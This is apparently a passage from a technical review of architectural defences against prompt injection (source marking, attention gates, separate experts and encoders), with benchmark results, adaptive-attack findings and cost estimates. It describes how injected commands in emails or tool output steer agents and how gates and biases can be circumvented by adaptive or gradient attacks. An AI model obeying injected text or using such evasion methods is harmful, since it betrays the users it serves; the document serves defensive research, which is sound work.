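The score dropped from 68.3 percent for the original model to 52.1 percent for ASIDE when the prompt included five solved questions before the real one, a common format known as 5-shot. On the easier MMLU test, it fell from 82.3 to 74.1 percent in the same format, but on school mathematics with eight examples it fell by only 2 points. The researchers labelled everything in these prompts as trusted, so the model rotated nothing, and the loss must come from how training changed its parameters.

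Performance on tool use fell far more. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Without an attack, the original model completed 63.2 percent of the tasks and ASIDE completed 9.5 percent, or 9 out of 95. Under attack, ASIDE completed 10.4 percent. No injection succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security, because ASIDE never obtained any tool output in 79 of the 95 attack-free tasks. When asked to work through an online to-do list, it wrote that it was fetching the list but made no tool call. In another task, it read a bill correctly but wrote something resembling a tool call as part of its answer and never paid.

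The model also had trouble understanding rotated text. One email asked for a proposal for a series of marketing videos about property developments, but the model summarised it as a request for advice on property tax credits. A defence is of little use to Maria if it makes her assistant misread Tom's email, even if the assistant never obeys him.

### Was the training data to blame?

Shilov and colleagues suggest that the few-shot losses come from training too many parameters on too narrow a set of examples. Every example was a single request with a single answer, so the model may have learned behavior that suits only that format. SecAlign trains the model differently, without rotation, but it used similar data and also lowered the 5-shot MMLU-Pro score, to 59.4 percent. The team's attention restriction, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, kept the score at 67.2 percent. These results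 make the explanation plausible for few-shot prompts. The team reported no few-shot scores for a model trained on ASIDE's data without the rotation, so we don't know how much of ASIDE's additional loss the rotation caused.

The team's own results suggest that narrow training data doesn't fully explain the poor performance on tool use. They trained two versions of the model on the same single-turn examples using adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that leave the original ones fixed. Without the rotation, the model completed 64.2 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than before training, so the data alone did no visible harm, at least with adapters. With the rotation, it completed 8.4 percent.

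The training data may still have made the rotation harmful. A model given rotated text has to relearn how to read it, and this one practiced only on short passages in single requests, never on a rotated result following a tool call. All eight ASIDE versions, including those trained on simulated attacks, completed between 5 and 11 percent of the attack-free tasks, but all eight were trained on single-turn data. The most likely explanation is that the rotation required a large adjustment and the data was too narrow to teach it properly.

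Training four versions of the same model could test this. Two would train on the narrow data and two on a broader set with long conversations, few-shot prompts and tool calls, in which every tool result carried its source label. Only one version in each pair would use the rotation. All four would train all their parameters, since the existing comparison without rotation covers only adapters. If the rotated model recovered its tool use with the broader data, the losses would come from this retrofit, and labs could fix them with better examples. If it still failed while the unrotated model did well, the rotation itself would be the cause.

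GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike the six in the original tests, and its router might send rotated tokens to experts that cannot handle them. Repeating the comparison on a model without a router would test for this problem. Repeating it with AIR would show whether tool use still works with a gentler form of marking.

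## Experiments that limit attention to untrusted text

Attention restriction directly limits how much information the rest of the text can take from untrusted tokens, whereas source marking relies on training to teach the model what a changed embedding means. Two groups published attention-restriction designs in autumn 2026. Zhang and colleagues' Provenance-Aware Transformer applies one restriction throughout the model, while Shilov and colleagues' Heads of Security lets each attention head learn its own. Both designs brought the success rate of prewritten attacks close to zero, but only Shilov and colleagues tested whether the model could still work with the restricted text.

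### How a bias scales attention

An attention head gives every earlier token a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, so adding b to a token's score multiplies its weight by eᵇ before the division. To multiply the weight by a gate of 0.1, the designers add log 0.1, or about −2.30, to the score.

Suppose a head compares one token from Maria's request with one from Tom's email, and both have a score of 2:

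| | Maria's token | Tom's token |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| e to the power of the score | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score with a gate of 0.1 on Tom's token | 2 | −0.30 |
| e to the power of the new score | 7.39 | 0.74 |
| New attention weight | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If both tokens had the same gate, the division would cancel it and the weights would stay at 0.50. A gate therefore changes the weights only when the text comes from more than one source.

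The gate also scales each token's weight separately and does not cap the email's total share of attention. If Maria's request has 20 tokens, Tom's email has 1,000 and all the scores are equal, a gate of 0.1 lowers the email's share only from 98 to 83 percent. An attacker can also counteract the gate with wording that raises a token's score by 2.3, which restores the token's old weight.

Researchers first used such biases without source labels, to make models follow instructions more closely. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three versions. PASTA weakens attention to everything except the instruction, but only in certain heads, which users typically have to find by testing the model first. SpotLight adjusts the bias until the instruction receives a minimum share of attention, which would help with long emails. InstABoost adds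 the same fixed bias in every head. The 2026 designs instead learn the size of the bias in training and apply it according to each token's source label.

### One rule for the whole model

Zhang and colleagues sort text into four rings, a term from operating systems. Ring 0 is the operator's text and Ring 1 the model's own earlier output. Ring 2 holds the user's text and anything else the application permits, and Ring 3 holds untrusted text. When token i attends to token j, the score becomes:

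score = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B(ring of i, ring of j)

B is a 4×4 table shared by every head in every layer, so the restriction consists of 16 numbers. Fourteen start at zero. The other two, which apply when the model's output or the user's text attends to Ring 3, start at a large negative number, −δ. The user's text is restricted because it may come after the email, and attention could then carry an injected command through it to the answer. The operator's text needs no restriction because it comes before the email and so cannot attend to it. The design also adds a learned vector for each ring to the embeddings, much as ISE does.

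The researchers retrofitted Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and SmolLM2, which has only 360 million parameters. The first stage of training used 105,000 examples of conversation, exam questions, school mathematics and code to get the models used to the ring labels. The second used 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contained an injection, to teach the models to ignore Ring 3. Both stages ran on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

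The group then tried three collections of attacks that differed from the training data. No model with the ring components followed more than 0.05 percent of the injections in any collection. Versions trained on the same data without those components followed up to 17.8 percent, so the low rates do not come from the training examples alone. Two gradient attacks succeeded about half the time against the original Llama 3 8B, but only 1.4 and 1.6 percent of the time against the version with ring components. These attacks searched for a single string that would work on many prompts, which is harder than tailoring one to each prompt.

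When the researchers set the 16 numbers to zero in the finished models, attack success on the three collections rose to between 12 and 98 percent. Llama 3 8B followed 77.8 percent of the injections in the largest collection, compared with 21.3 percent before any of this training. This is probably because the bias hid the injected text during the second stage, so the model never had to learn to ignore it. These models therefore depend heavily on the bias. Source marking might still work by itself, but the group did not test this by training a version with the ring vectors and no bias.

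To measure utility, a judge model compared each version's answers with those of the original model on 805 ordinary prompts. A win rate of 50 percent means the two were equally good:

| Model | Same training, no ring components | With ring components |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 42.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the design preserves utility because three of the four models end up near 50 percent or above it. The gap between the columns better measures the ring components' effect on utility. Llama 3 8B lost 9 points, more than chance would explain with 805 prompts, while Mistral gained 15, so the components had no consistent effect on ordinary prompts. But these prompts contained no untrusted text, so the restriction never applied.

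### Which text carried the untrusted label

In the second stage of training, the useful text in each example belonged to Ring 2, and only the injected command inside it belonged to Ring 3. In Tom's email, this scheme would put "I have booked the venue for Thursday" in Ring 2 and "Please reply to confirm" in Ring 3. An application can label text this way only if it has already identified the injected sentence, and then it could delete that sentence instead.

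The group built one of its four test sets the same way as the training data, but it does not explain how it labelled the other three, which produced the 0.05 percent figure. If only the injections were in Ring 3, the result means that the models can ignore injections someone has already located. If whole documents were in Ring 3, the models may have ignored the injections because they could barely read the documents, in which case they would have failed the user's task too. The paper does not report accuracy on legitimate tasks during an attack, so its results fit either explanation.

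Another test has the same weakness. The researchers put jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, in Ring 3 and the legitimate task in other rings. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from as much as 41 percent to zero, but the model could not have complied with harmful requests it had no access to.

In practice, an application can identify Tom's email as outside content but not which of its sentences are safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting all such content in Ring 3, and they acknowledge that the model would then suppress useful text as strongly as injected text. They do not publish the value of δ. If it were 10, for example, each of the email's tokens would keep about 0.005 percent of its weight. With a 20-token request and otherwise equal scores, a 500-token email would receive about 0.1 percent of the attention, and Maria would be unlikely to get a usable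 summary. Zhang and colleagues also propose dividing outside sources into trusted and untrusted rings, but an attacker who got a command into a trusted source would face no restriction.

An experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when every tool result carries the untrusted label. They applied one fixed gate to untrusted text in all heads of GPT-OSS-20B and ran the agent tasks of AgentDojo under attack:

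| Weight of untrusted tokens relative to others | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| About 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| About 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| About 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

A mild restriction reduced successful attacks and helped the model complete tasks, but one strong enough to stop nearly all attacks also kept the model from doing much of its work. On the harder AgentDyn benchmark, the model completed only 2.7 percent of tasks under the strictest gate. A Provenance-Aware Transformer might do better because its training lets the rest of the model adapt to the restriction, and because it lets the email's tokens attend to one another. Until someone tests it with whole documents in Ring 3, its near-zero attack rates are weak evidence of how well it would protect an assistant that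 reads email.

### A gate for each head

The last row of the table shows the advantage of Heads of Security. Earlier research had found that attention heads specialise, with some copying text and others involved in following instructions. Shilov and colleagues reasoned that a model could limit what the instruction-following heads take from an email while other heads continued to read it. Each head therefore has its own table of gates:

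a = softmax(qKᵀ / √d + log σ(g))

The function σ turns g, a learned number for each pair of sources, into a gate between 0 and 1. The three sources are trusted text, untrusted text and template tokens, such as role tags, so each head's table has nine entries. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so it needs 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 learned numbers, less than a millionth of its parameter count. SecAlign trains 349 million parameters in the same model.

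All the gates start at the same value, which the softmax cancels, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only the gates. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers used about 16,400 pairs of responses, in which the better response followed the user and the worse one followed an injection. Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but some learned to attend more to it.

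In most of the agent tests, the researchers labelled all tool output as untrusted, as a simple real application would. On AgentDojo, the gates cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1 to 0.9 percent, and the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack rose from 53.7 to 58.5 percent. In WASP, where an agent browses copies of Reddit and GitLab, the researchers labelled the sites' fixed buttons as trusted and anything users could have written as untrusted. This labelling requires more work from the application but relies only on knowing how the page is built.

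The gated models also scored nearly as well as the ungated ones on standard exams. With five solved questions in the prompt, gating lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 56.3 to 54.8 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 82.8 to 82.4 percent on MMLU. SecAlign scored 16.1 and 28.4 percent on the same exams, often because it answered one of the solved questions instead of the real one. But the gated models' good scores are largely a result of the test's design, because the researchers labelled everything in these prompts except the template tokens as trusted, which left the gates almost nothing to restrict.

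A test with three-turn conversations is more informative because one turn in each conversation contained untrusted data. The original Llama followed 97 to 100 percent of the instructions, and the gated version followed nearly as many on every turn. When the untrusted data was in the second turn, SecAlign followed only 43 percent of that turn's instructions.

### How the gates held up against adaptive attacks

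Shilov and colleagues used two kinds of adaptive attack. In RL-Hammer, a small language model learns by trial and error to rewrite an attacker's request until the target obeys it. It sees the target's responses but not its parameters. The researchers trained several of these attackers against different targets, then tried each on 100 new requests. The most successful attacker against each model achieved:

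| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

These results are much better than SecAlign's, but they may overstate how hard the gated models are to break. This kind of attacker learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2 percent of its training attempts, while the one trained against the gated Llama never succeeded. Attackers trained against SecAlign had far more successes to learn from, and they achieved the highest success rates in the table against both gated models.

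The protection also depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. The GPT-OSS-20B figures above are for medium reasoning effort. At low effort, an attacker trained against the gated model in that mode succeeded in 40 percent of its training attempts and on 36 percent of the new requests, compared with 82 percent for the best attacker against SecAlign. The same attacker succeeded only 4 percent of the time when the model reasoned at medium effort.

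The second attack has full access to the model and searches for a string of 120 tokens that makes it obey. The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spend 50 rounds improving the attack specifically against the gates. They then measured how much computation it took to break half of the test cases for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Test | No defence or SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
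| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The gates roughly tripled the computation the attack needed, but it needed little to begin with. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 6 × 10¹⁶ would take it about a minute, or several minutes in practice. When allowed 10¹⁷ operations, the attack succeeded against the gated model in 90 percent of the InjecAgent cases, compared with 95 percent for the original model and 100 percent for SecAlign. In a test of 20 cases on Llama-3.3-70B, too few to rank the two defences, it succeeded in 12 without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates.

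Anyone who can download a model can run this attack. A lab that keeps its parameters secret faces conditions closer to those in the RL-Hammer tests, where the gates did much better.

### What the gates cost

The largest loss was the one described above on AgentDyn, where Llama-3.3-70B completed about nine fewer of the 60 tasks with the gates. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed every task in *AgentDyn* so that the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside content, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. They argue that earlier benchmarks contained few such instructions, so a defence could score well by ignoring every instruction in outside content.

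Helpful instructions are a likely cause of the loss, but they may not be the only one. SecAlign was trained on similar data to ignore injections, yet it completed more AgentDyn tasks than the original model. The tasks are also long, averaging 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. A model that handled each step correctly 95 percent of the time would finish only about 70 percent of seven-step tasks, so a slight decline in how well it reads tool output could cause a much larger drop in completed tasks. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

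Shilov and colleagues also trained four versions of the gates for GPT-OSS-20B, changing only the learning rate, which sets how far the gates move at each training step. The results show a trade-off between security and utility:

| Learning rate | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attack success | WASP tasks completed | WASP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 58.3% | 38.2% | 56.2% | 10.2% |
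| 0.01 | 55.0% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.025 | 50.0% | 5.5% | 51.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 50.0% | 3.9% | 47.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 41.7% | 0.9% | 41.6% | 0.2% |

The columns for completed tasks show runs without an attack. At the lowest learning rate, the model completed two fewer of the 60 AgentDyn tasks and did no worse on WASP, while attacks succeeded much less often. At the highest rate, the number of tasks it completed fell by more than a quarter on both benchmarks. The group's main results for GPT-OSS-20B use the highest rate, and the group reports no adaptive attacks on the models trained at lower rates. A lab therefore cannot assume that the model that loses the least capability would also have the strongest protection.

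The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at warning users about injections, reducing the share it flagged from 11 to 3 percent. To find the cause, the researchers switched off some of the gates. The model flagged 3.6 percent of injections with only the gates that reduce attention to untrusted text, and 28.2 percent with only those that increase it, more than twice the original model's rate.

This suggests that attention gates don't have to make a model worse at detecting attacks. The training examples rewarded the model for carrying out the user's task, not for reporting the injection, so adding examples in which the better response includes a warning might help. The version that flagged 28.2 percent sent unauthorised emails in 0.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent for the original model. Since the original model's rate was already so low, the test was too easy to show whether that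 version would resist a determined attacker.

Finally, the gates do not work directly with every kind of model, because they need a separate score for each pair of tokens. Standard attention provides these scores. Linear attention, which needs less computation on long texts, combines everything the model has read into a running summary of fixed size. By the time the model answers Maria, her words and Tom's are already mixed in that summary, and there is no separate weight on his words for a gate to reduce. Shilov and colleagues say that such models would need a different gating mechanism. The bias in a Provenance-Aware Transformer has the same limitation. If a model combines both kinds of layer and has gates only on the standard ones, the email could still influence the answer through the linear layers.

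## Evidence on separate experts and separate encoders

No research group appears to have trained a language model with separate experts or encoders for trusted and untrusted text. The nearest evidence comes from models divided for other purposes, such as handling images, combining data that its owners will not share, or controlling access to dangerous knowledge. These experiments show whether a label can determine which parameters process a token, and how the division affects compute use and quality. None measured whether the model followed injected commands.

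### Letting a label choose the experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are alternative versions of the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Separating experts by trust would require the application's source label to override the router, which normally picks the experts with the highest scores.

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built such an override to reserve newly trained experts for authorised users. They add a second term to each score:

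score of expert e = zₑ(h) + mₑ(τ)

Here h is the token's representation, zₑ is the router's ordinary score for an expert, and τ is the request's authorisation, which comes from software outside the model. The term mₑ is 0 for experts the request may use and −∞ for the rest. The router adds mₑ to zₑ before it picks the experts with the highest scores, so no wording in the request can make it select a forbidden expert.

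The two researchers added 16 private experts to each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and trained only those experts on about 8,500 examples of tool use. They wrote 64 test scenarios, including some in which a request imitated a system message or arrived with malformed authorisation. The private experts stayed off in all 96 cases where they were supposed to.

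The version with private experts scored 21.3 points higher than the original model on one test of tool use, 5 points higher on another and 0.6 points lower on a third. Most of the 21.3-point gain came from the extra training, since an adapter with almost the same number of trained parameters and no separation gained 20 points on the same test. The separation therefore did no visible harm, at least in two layers.

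A design based on trust would need to set τ separately for each token, because Maria's request and Tom's email are part of the same input. The formula allows this, but Huang and Singh assigned one value to each whole request, so no single request used both sets of experts.

Models that handle several types of data do combine different parameters in one input. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, gave text, images and speech their own feed-forward blocks, normalisation steps and attention matrices. The matrices turn a token's representation x into its query and key:

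qᵢ = W_Q(type of i) · xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K(type of j) · xⱼ

The model then compares every query with every earlier key as usual, so a text token can use information from an image even though different matrices produced the text's query and the image's key. The model is given each token's type and doesn't have to learn or guess it. In a trust-divided model, the source label would replace the type, and words from Maria and Tom could alternate in one sequence as text and images do here.

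### What the division does to training

At 7 billion active parameters, the Mixture-of-Transformers matched an ordinary model's final results on held-out text and images with 55.8 percent of the training compute. Both models did the same amount of computation per token, but the Mixture-of-Transformers stored far more parameters because each type of data had its own copy of nearly every weight.

A model divided by trust probably wouldn't train this much faster. Text and images differ so much that an ordinary model already represents them in separate regions, and Liang and colleagues argue that the two compete for its parameters during training. Maria's request and Tom's email are both in English, so separating them would probably help less. Even for text and images, the benefit to text was marginal or absent in a second setup, where the model learned images through a different training objective.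 But the experiments show that dividing parameters by a fixed label need not slow training.

The division can still waste hardware. Graphics processors work best on large, even batches, and they may sit partly idle when one type of token greatly outnumbers the other, as in a 20-token request with a 1,000-token email. Liang and colleagues suggest combining similar work from several users' requests, which a large provider could do more easily than a small one.

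Another difficulty is that the trusted and untrusted experts would need much of the same knowledge, such as what a projector is, whereas text parameters never have to draw a picture. If every training example updated only one set of experts, each set would learn from only part of the data.

*FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), shows how well experts can cooperate after training on different data. The project lets organisations contribute to a model without sharing their documents. Each one starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, copies its feed-forward blocks and trains the copies on its own data, while the original blocks stay frozen and serve as an anchor. The copies then become experts in a combined model. A test with four experts gave these average scores:

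| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Combined experts, trained without the anchor | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo, before a final adjustment of the router | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, after the adjustment | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same training compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, double the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo slightly outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts with the same compute. The ordinary model did better when trained on all the same data, but that took twice the compute, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from separation. The anchor clearly helps. A lab adding untrusted experts could use the same approach by copying the existing experts and training the copies beside the frozen originals.

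FlexOlmo's router would not be suitable for security. It sends mathematical text to the mathematics expert regardless of who wrote it, so an attacker could influence the choice of expert through wording. Huang and Singh cite published attacks on learned routers as a reason not to rely on one as a security boundary.

### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

Related research controls which parameters learn from which examples. During training, the gradient shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on an example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks parts of the gradient so chosen examples change only chosen parameters. A developer can later delete those parameters and most of the knowledge they hold.

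Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a version of this method, selective gradient masking, to a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. After the researchers deleted these parts, the model was as good on general subjects as an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less compute (the paper also gives 6 percent). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it was as good as one trained with 38 percent less.

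The paper's results from before the deletion are more relevant to trust, because a model that reads email has to keep both sets of parameters. At that stage, the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less compute. It learned much more when the researchers let biology articles also update some of the other parameters. A lab should therefore avoid confining everything a model learns from untrusted text to a small part of the network.

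In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use a large shared block that processes every token and add small modules for particular subjects. The label on the training data, rather than a router, determines which module is active. They trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. In a small test on children's stories, their model did as well on the common topics as an ordinary model 94 percent of the way through its training.

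A trust-based version could add one small module for untrusted text. In the 800-million-parameter model of Roland and colleagues, each module was a tenth as wide as the shared block, so it would add little storage. But Tom's words would also pass through the same large block as Maria's. The module would adjust how the model represents his email, so the design would be closer to source marking than to fully separate experts.

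A model trained with gradient masking largely sorted unlabelled text by itself, which would be very useful if it carried over to instructions and data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained the model on English and Spanish stories, used the masking to confine Spanish to a separate set of parameters, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining parameters learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as they normally would from 965,000.

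Web text has no source labels. A few labelled examples are less likely to be enough here than for separating Spanish from English, because an instruction looks the same whoever writes it. The model could infer the source only from context, which an attacker can manipulate.

### Dividing a finished model

The most recent retrofit suggests that developers can rearrange a large model's experts without much damage. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added eight experts to every layer of three finished models, each with at least 26 billion parameters, then moved hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity into the new experts. The modified models scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower on the MMLU exam than the originals given the same further training.

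Some of this loss may come from deliberately weakening the original experts to make them forget the hazardous material. Untrusted experts would not require that step. But the new experts in this experiment specialised in one subject, while untrusted experts would have to handle any subject that might come up in an email.

The experiment also shows that a router trained to separate text may do so only partially. The new experts received 65 to 76 percent of the routing weight for biology text, but only 35 to 47 percent for cybersecurity text. A label and a hard mask, as in the private-expert system, would guarantee a share of 100 percent.

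None of this shows that separate experts would resist injections. In every design above, information still passes between tokens through attention. The untrusted experts would process Tom's sentence, and attention would then carry the result to the place where the model decides what to do next. There, the trusted experts would process it mixed with other information. The model would be safe only if training taught the untrusted experts to represent the sentence as something Tom asked for, and the trusted experts not to treat that request as an instruction.

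Success in removing knowledge from a model is weak evidence here for the same reason. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues expect that a model without certain knowledge could still use it if someone put it in the prompt, and an injected command also arrives in the prompt.

A developer could test whether separate experts help by repeating the intervention that Zverev and colleagues performed on ASIDE. The developer would send an email containing an injected command through the untrusted experts, then send the same email through the trusted ones. If the model obeyed the command much more often in the second run, the separation would account for some of its resistance to injected commands.

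### How cross-attention connects two networks

Separate encoders divide the model further, because the email never passes through the network that writes the answer. An encoder reads the email and turns each token into a vector hⱼ. A decoder writes the answer, and consults those vectors through cross-attention. In each layer that has this step, the decoder does the following for the word it is about to write:

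1. It computes a query q from its own state, which reflects the request and the answer so far.
2. It computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each of the encoder's vectors.
3. It uses the query and keys to compute a weighted average of the values, as in ordinary attention.
4. It adds that average to its own state.

The only difference from ordinary attention is that the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the email's vectors do not change as the decoder writes the answer.

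Suppose the email has two parts, "I have booked the venue for Thursday" and "Please reply to confirm", with scores of 1 and 3. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the decoder's state draws mostly on the second part, which contains the request. Later layers then determine whether the model reports the request or carries it out, as in a standard model.

Cross-attention may even guarantee that the decoder attends to the email. In an ordinary attention head, Tom's words and Maria's share a total weight of one. A head that can look only at the email must divide that whole weight among Tom's words. The decoder can learn to give that head's output little influence, but it can't reduce the head's total attention weight on the email.

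The connection is also wide. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 needs only 17. The encoder can therefore pass on everything in the email, including the command and its tone. It has to pass on much of this for the decoder's output to inform Maria that Tom wants a confirmation.

The design does give the decoder a reliable sign of where text came from. If some heads read only the trusted prompt and others read only the email, an attacker cannot make the email arrive through the heads that read the prompt. The decoder receives this signal in every layer that uses cross-attention, whereas ASIDE supplies it once, at the input. The impossibility theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply to separate encoders, but with such a wide connection between the encoders and the decoder, the decoder's behaviour would still depend on what it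 learned in training.

### Encoder-decoder models at the same scale

A lab would also want to know whether encoder-decoder models can compete with the decoder-only models that now dominate. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compares the two at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers updated the encoder-decoder design with techniques from recent decoder-only models, pretrained both kinds on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, and then trained them to follow instructions.

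The decoder-only models used compute more efficiently during pretraining. The encoder-decoder models improved with size at a similar rate and handled texts longer than those in training about as well. After instruction training, they matched or beat the decoder-only models on various tasks and were substantially more efficient to run. A lab might therefore spend more on training an encoder-decoder model and recover some of that money when running it.

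Labs may not have to train such models from scratch either. Google built its T5Gemma encoder-decoder models from finished decoder-only models, reusing the existing parameters for both halves and continuing training.

Neither project separates trusted from untrusted text, though. In a normal encoder-decoder model, one encoder processes the whole prompt, so Maria's request and Tom's email would mix before reaching the decoder. Separate encoders would prevent that, but the email's encoder would then have no access to Maria's request. If she wanted one clause from a 40-page contract, the contract's encoder would have to preserve every detail that any question might need. The comparison therefore supports encoder-decoder models in general more than the two-encoder version, and it only covers models up to 8 billion parameters.

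### Replacing the vectors with a form

An encoder that can pass on only a day of the week offers a guarantee that cross-attention cannot, but it is little use for most emails. A more practical version would fill in a form with four fields: the type of message (five options), the day (seven), the hour (24), and whether the sender wants a reply (yes or no). There are only 5 × 7 × 24 × 2 = 1,680 ways to fill it in. Ordinary software can reject anything that does not fit the form, and Tom cannot use his own wording to persuade the decoder.

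The assistant could still tell Maria that Tom has arranged something for Thursday and wants a reply, but it could not mention the projector because the form has no field for it. A free-text field called "things to bring" would fix that, but it would also give an attacker somewhere to write a command. A list of permitted items would be safer, but someone would have to anticipate what people might ask Maria to bring.

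In some cases the software could work around the gap by showing Maria the relevant sentence from the email next to the assistant's answer, without passing the sentence to the decoder. She would learn about the projector, but the assistant could not reason about it, so it could not, for example, check whether she owns one.

*ResumeShield* (2026), a study of automated CV screening, describes designs of this kind as a way to limit the consequences of an injection rather than prevent it. If a candidate hides an instruction in a CV and the encoder returns only a score from 1 to 10, the instruction may raise the score from 4 to 9, but it cannot make the system send out other candidates' files, though for a recruiter the inflated score may be the main problem.

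The guarantee comes from the form, not the encoder. A developer can get the same protection by having an ordinary language model read the email in a separate session, without access to tools, and return the completed form. A purpose-built encoder might cost less to run, but this simpler option weakens the case for training one. The two-encoder design would have to be justified by tasks that need a wide connection, where its security is untested.

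### Long tasks and the model's own notes

Agents make every version of separation harder, because they read and write over many turns. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to organise the whole event. It reads Tom's email, looks up projectors online, asks Maria about the budget, reads a reply from a caterer and keeps notes as it goes.

Separate experts can handle alternating sources without difficulty because each token has its own label. Alternation is more awkward for an encoder that reads in both directions, as many do, because its representation of each word depends on the words after it. Adding the caterer's reply to the same input therefore means processing Tom's email again. The application can avoid this by encoding each document separately, but then the decoder has to connect the caterer's reply to the message it answers, because the encoder cannot.

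Trust can also change during a task, whereas an image stays an image. After reading the summary, Maria may say, "Yes, do what Tom asks." His request is now authorised, but the model has already processed it through the experts for untrusted text and stored the resulting keys and values. To treat the email as trusted, the model would have to reprocess it and any later text that drew on it. Huang and Singh's system similarly does not reuse stored keys and values when the authorisation changes.

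The alternative is to keep the email labeled as untrusted and let the trusted experts follow it on Maria's instruction. This would take fewer resources, but the model would have to be able to follow instructions in untrusted text under certain conditions, and an attacker would try to imitate those conditions.

The assistant's notes are harder still. After reading the email it might write: "Venue booked for Thursday. Confirm projector with Tom." The first sentence is a fact from Tom, and the second could be Tom's request or the assistant's own plan. Each way of labelling the note has a drawback:

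| Label for the note | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Trusted | A command copied from an email gains the authority of the user |
| Untrusted if the model had read anything untrusted | After the first email, the assistant can no longer follow its own plans |
| A separate label for the model's own text | The label shows who wrote the note, but not where its content came from |
| A label for each sentence | The model must judge the origin of each sentence, and an attacker can try to mislead it |

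Zhang and colleagues give the model's own text a separate ring, but they initially restrict attention only to the ring for untrusted text. If the model copies a command from an email into its notes, the restriction doesn't apply to the copy.

Other researchers have narrowed the problem to avoid this difficulty. *SecPO* defines prompt injection to include only cases where someone tells the agent which text is trusted, not cases where the agent has to work it out from context. Zverev and colleagues limited ASIDE to single requests, where the roles are well defined, and left longer conversations for later work. Both choices make experiments cleaner, but they exclude the situations in which many agents mostly operate.

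Structured notes would help with facts. The application could store "venue day: Thursday" with its source, Tom's email, and label the entry untrusted whenever the model reads it again. Plans are harder to label because they can combine the user's goals with untrusted claims. If the assistant reads on the venue's website that the room has no projector and decides to rent one, the decision serves Maria's goal but depends on a stranger's claim. The assistant has to act on its decision to be useful, but if the claim is false, it could waste her money.

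## An estimate of the price in compute, data and capability

A lab could probably add source marking or attention restriction to a frontier model for $15 million to $20 million. Separate experts would cost about $100 million and separate encoders about $300 million. Either would cost $2.6 billion if the lab had to pay for a whole extra training run. A delay to the lab's next model could cost more than the cheaper designs. These estimates combine published figures with assumptions, which are marked with the word "assume".

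### The compute for a small retrofit

A standard formula gives the compute needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small AI company, explains the 6 in the formula. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads the text. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes the equivalent of four more operations per parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters that process a given token. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are usually a minority of the work.

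The Provenance-Aware Transformer of Zhang and colleagues makes a good worked example, because they published the size of both training stages:

| Stage | Examples | Maximum tokens each | Passes | Total tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
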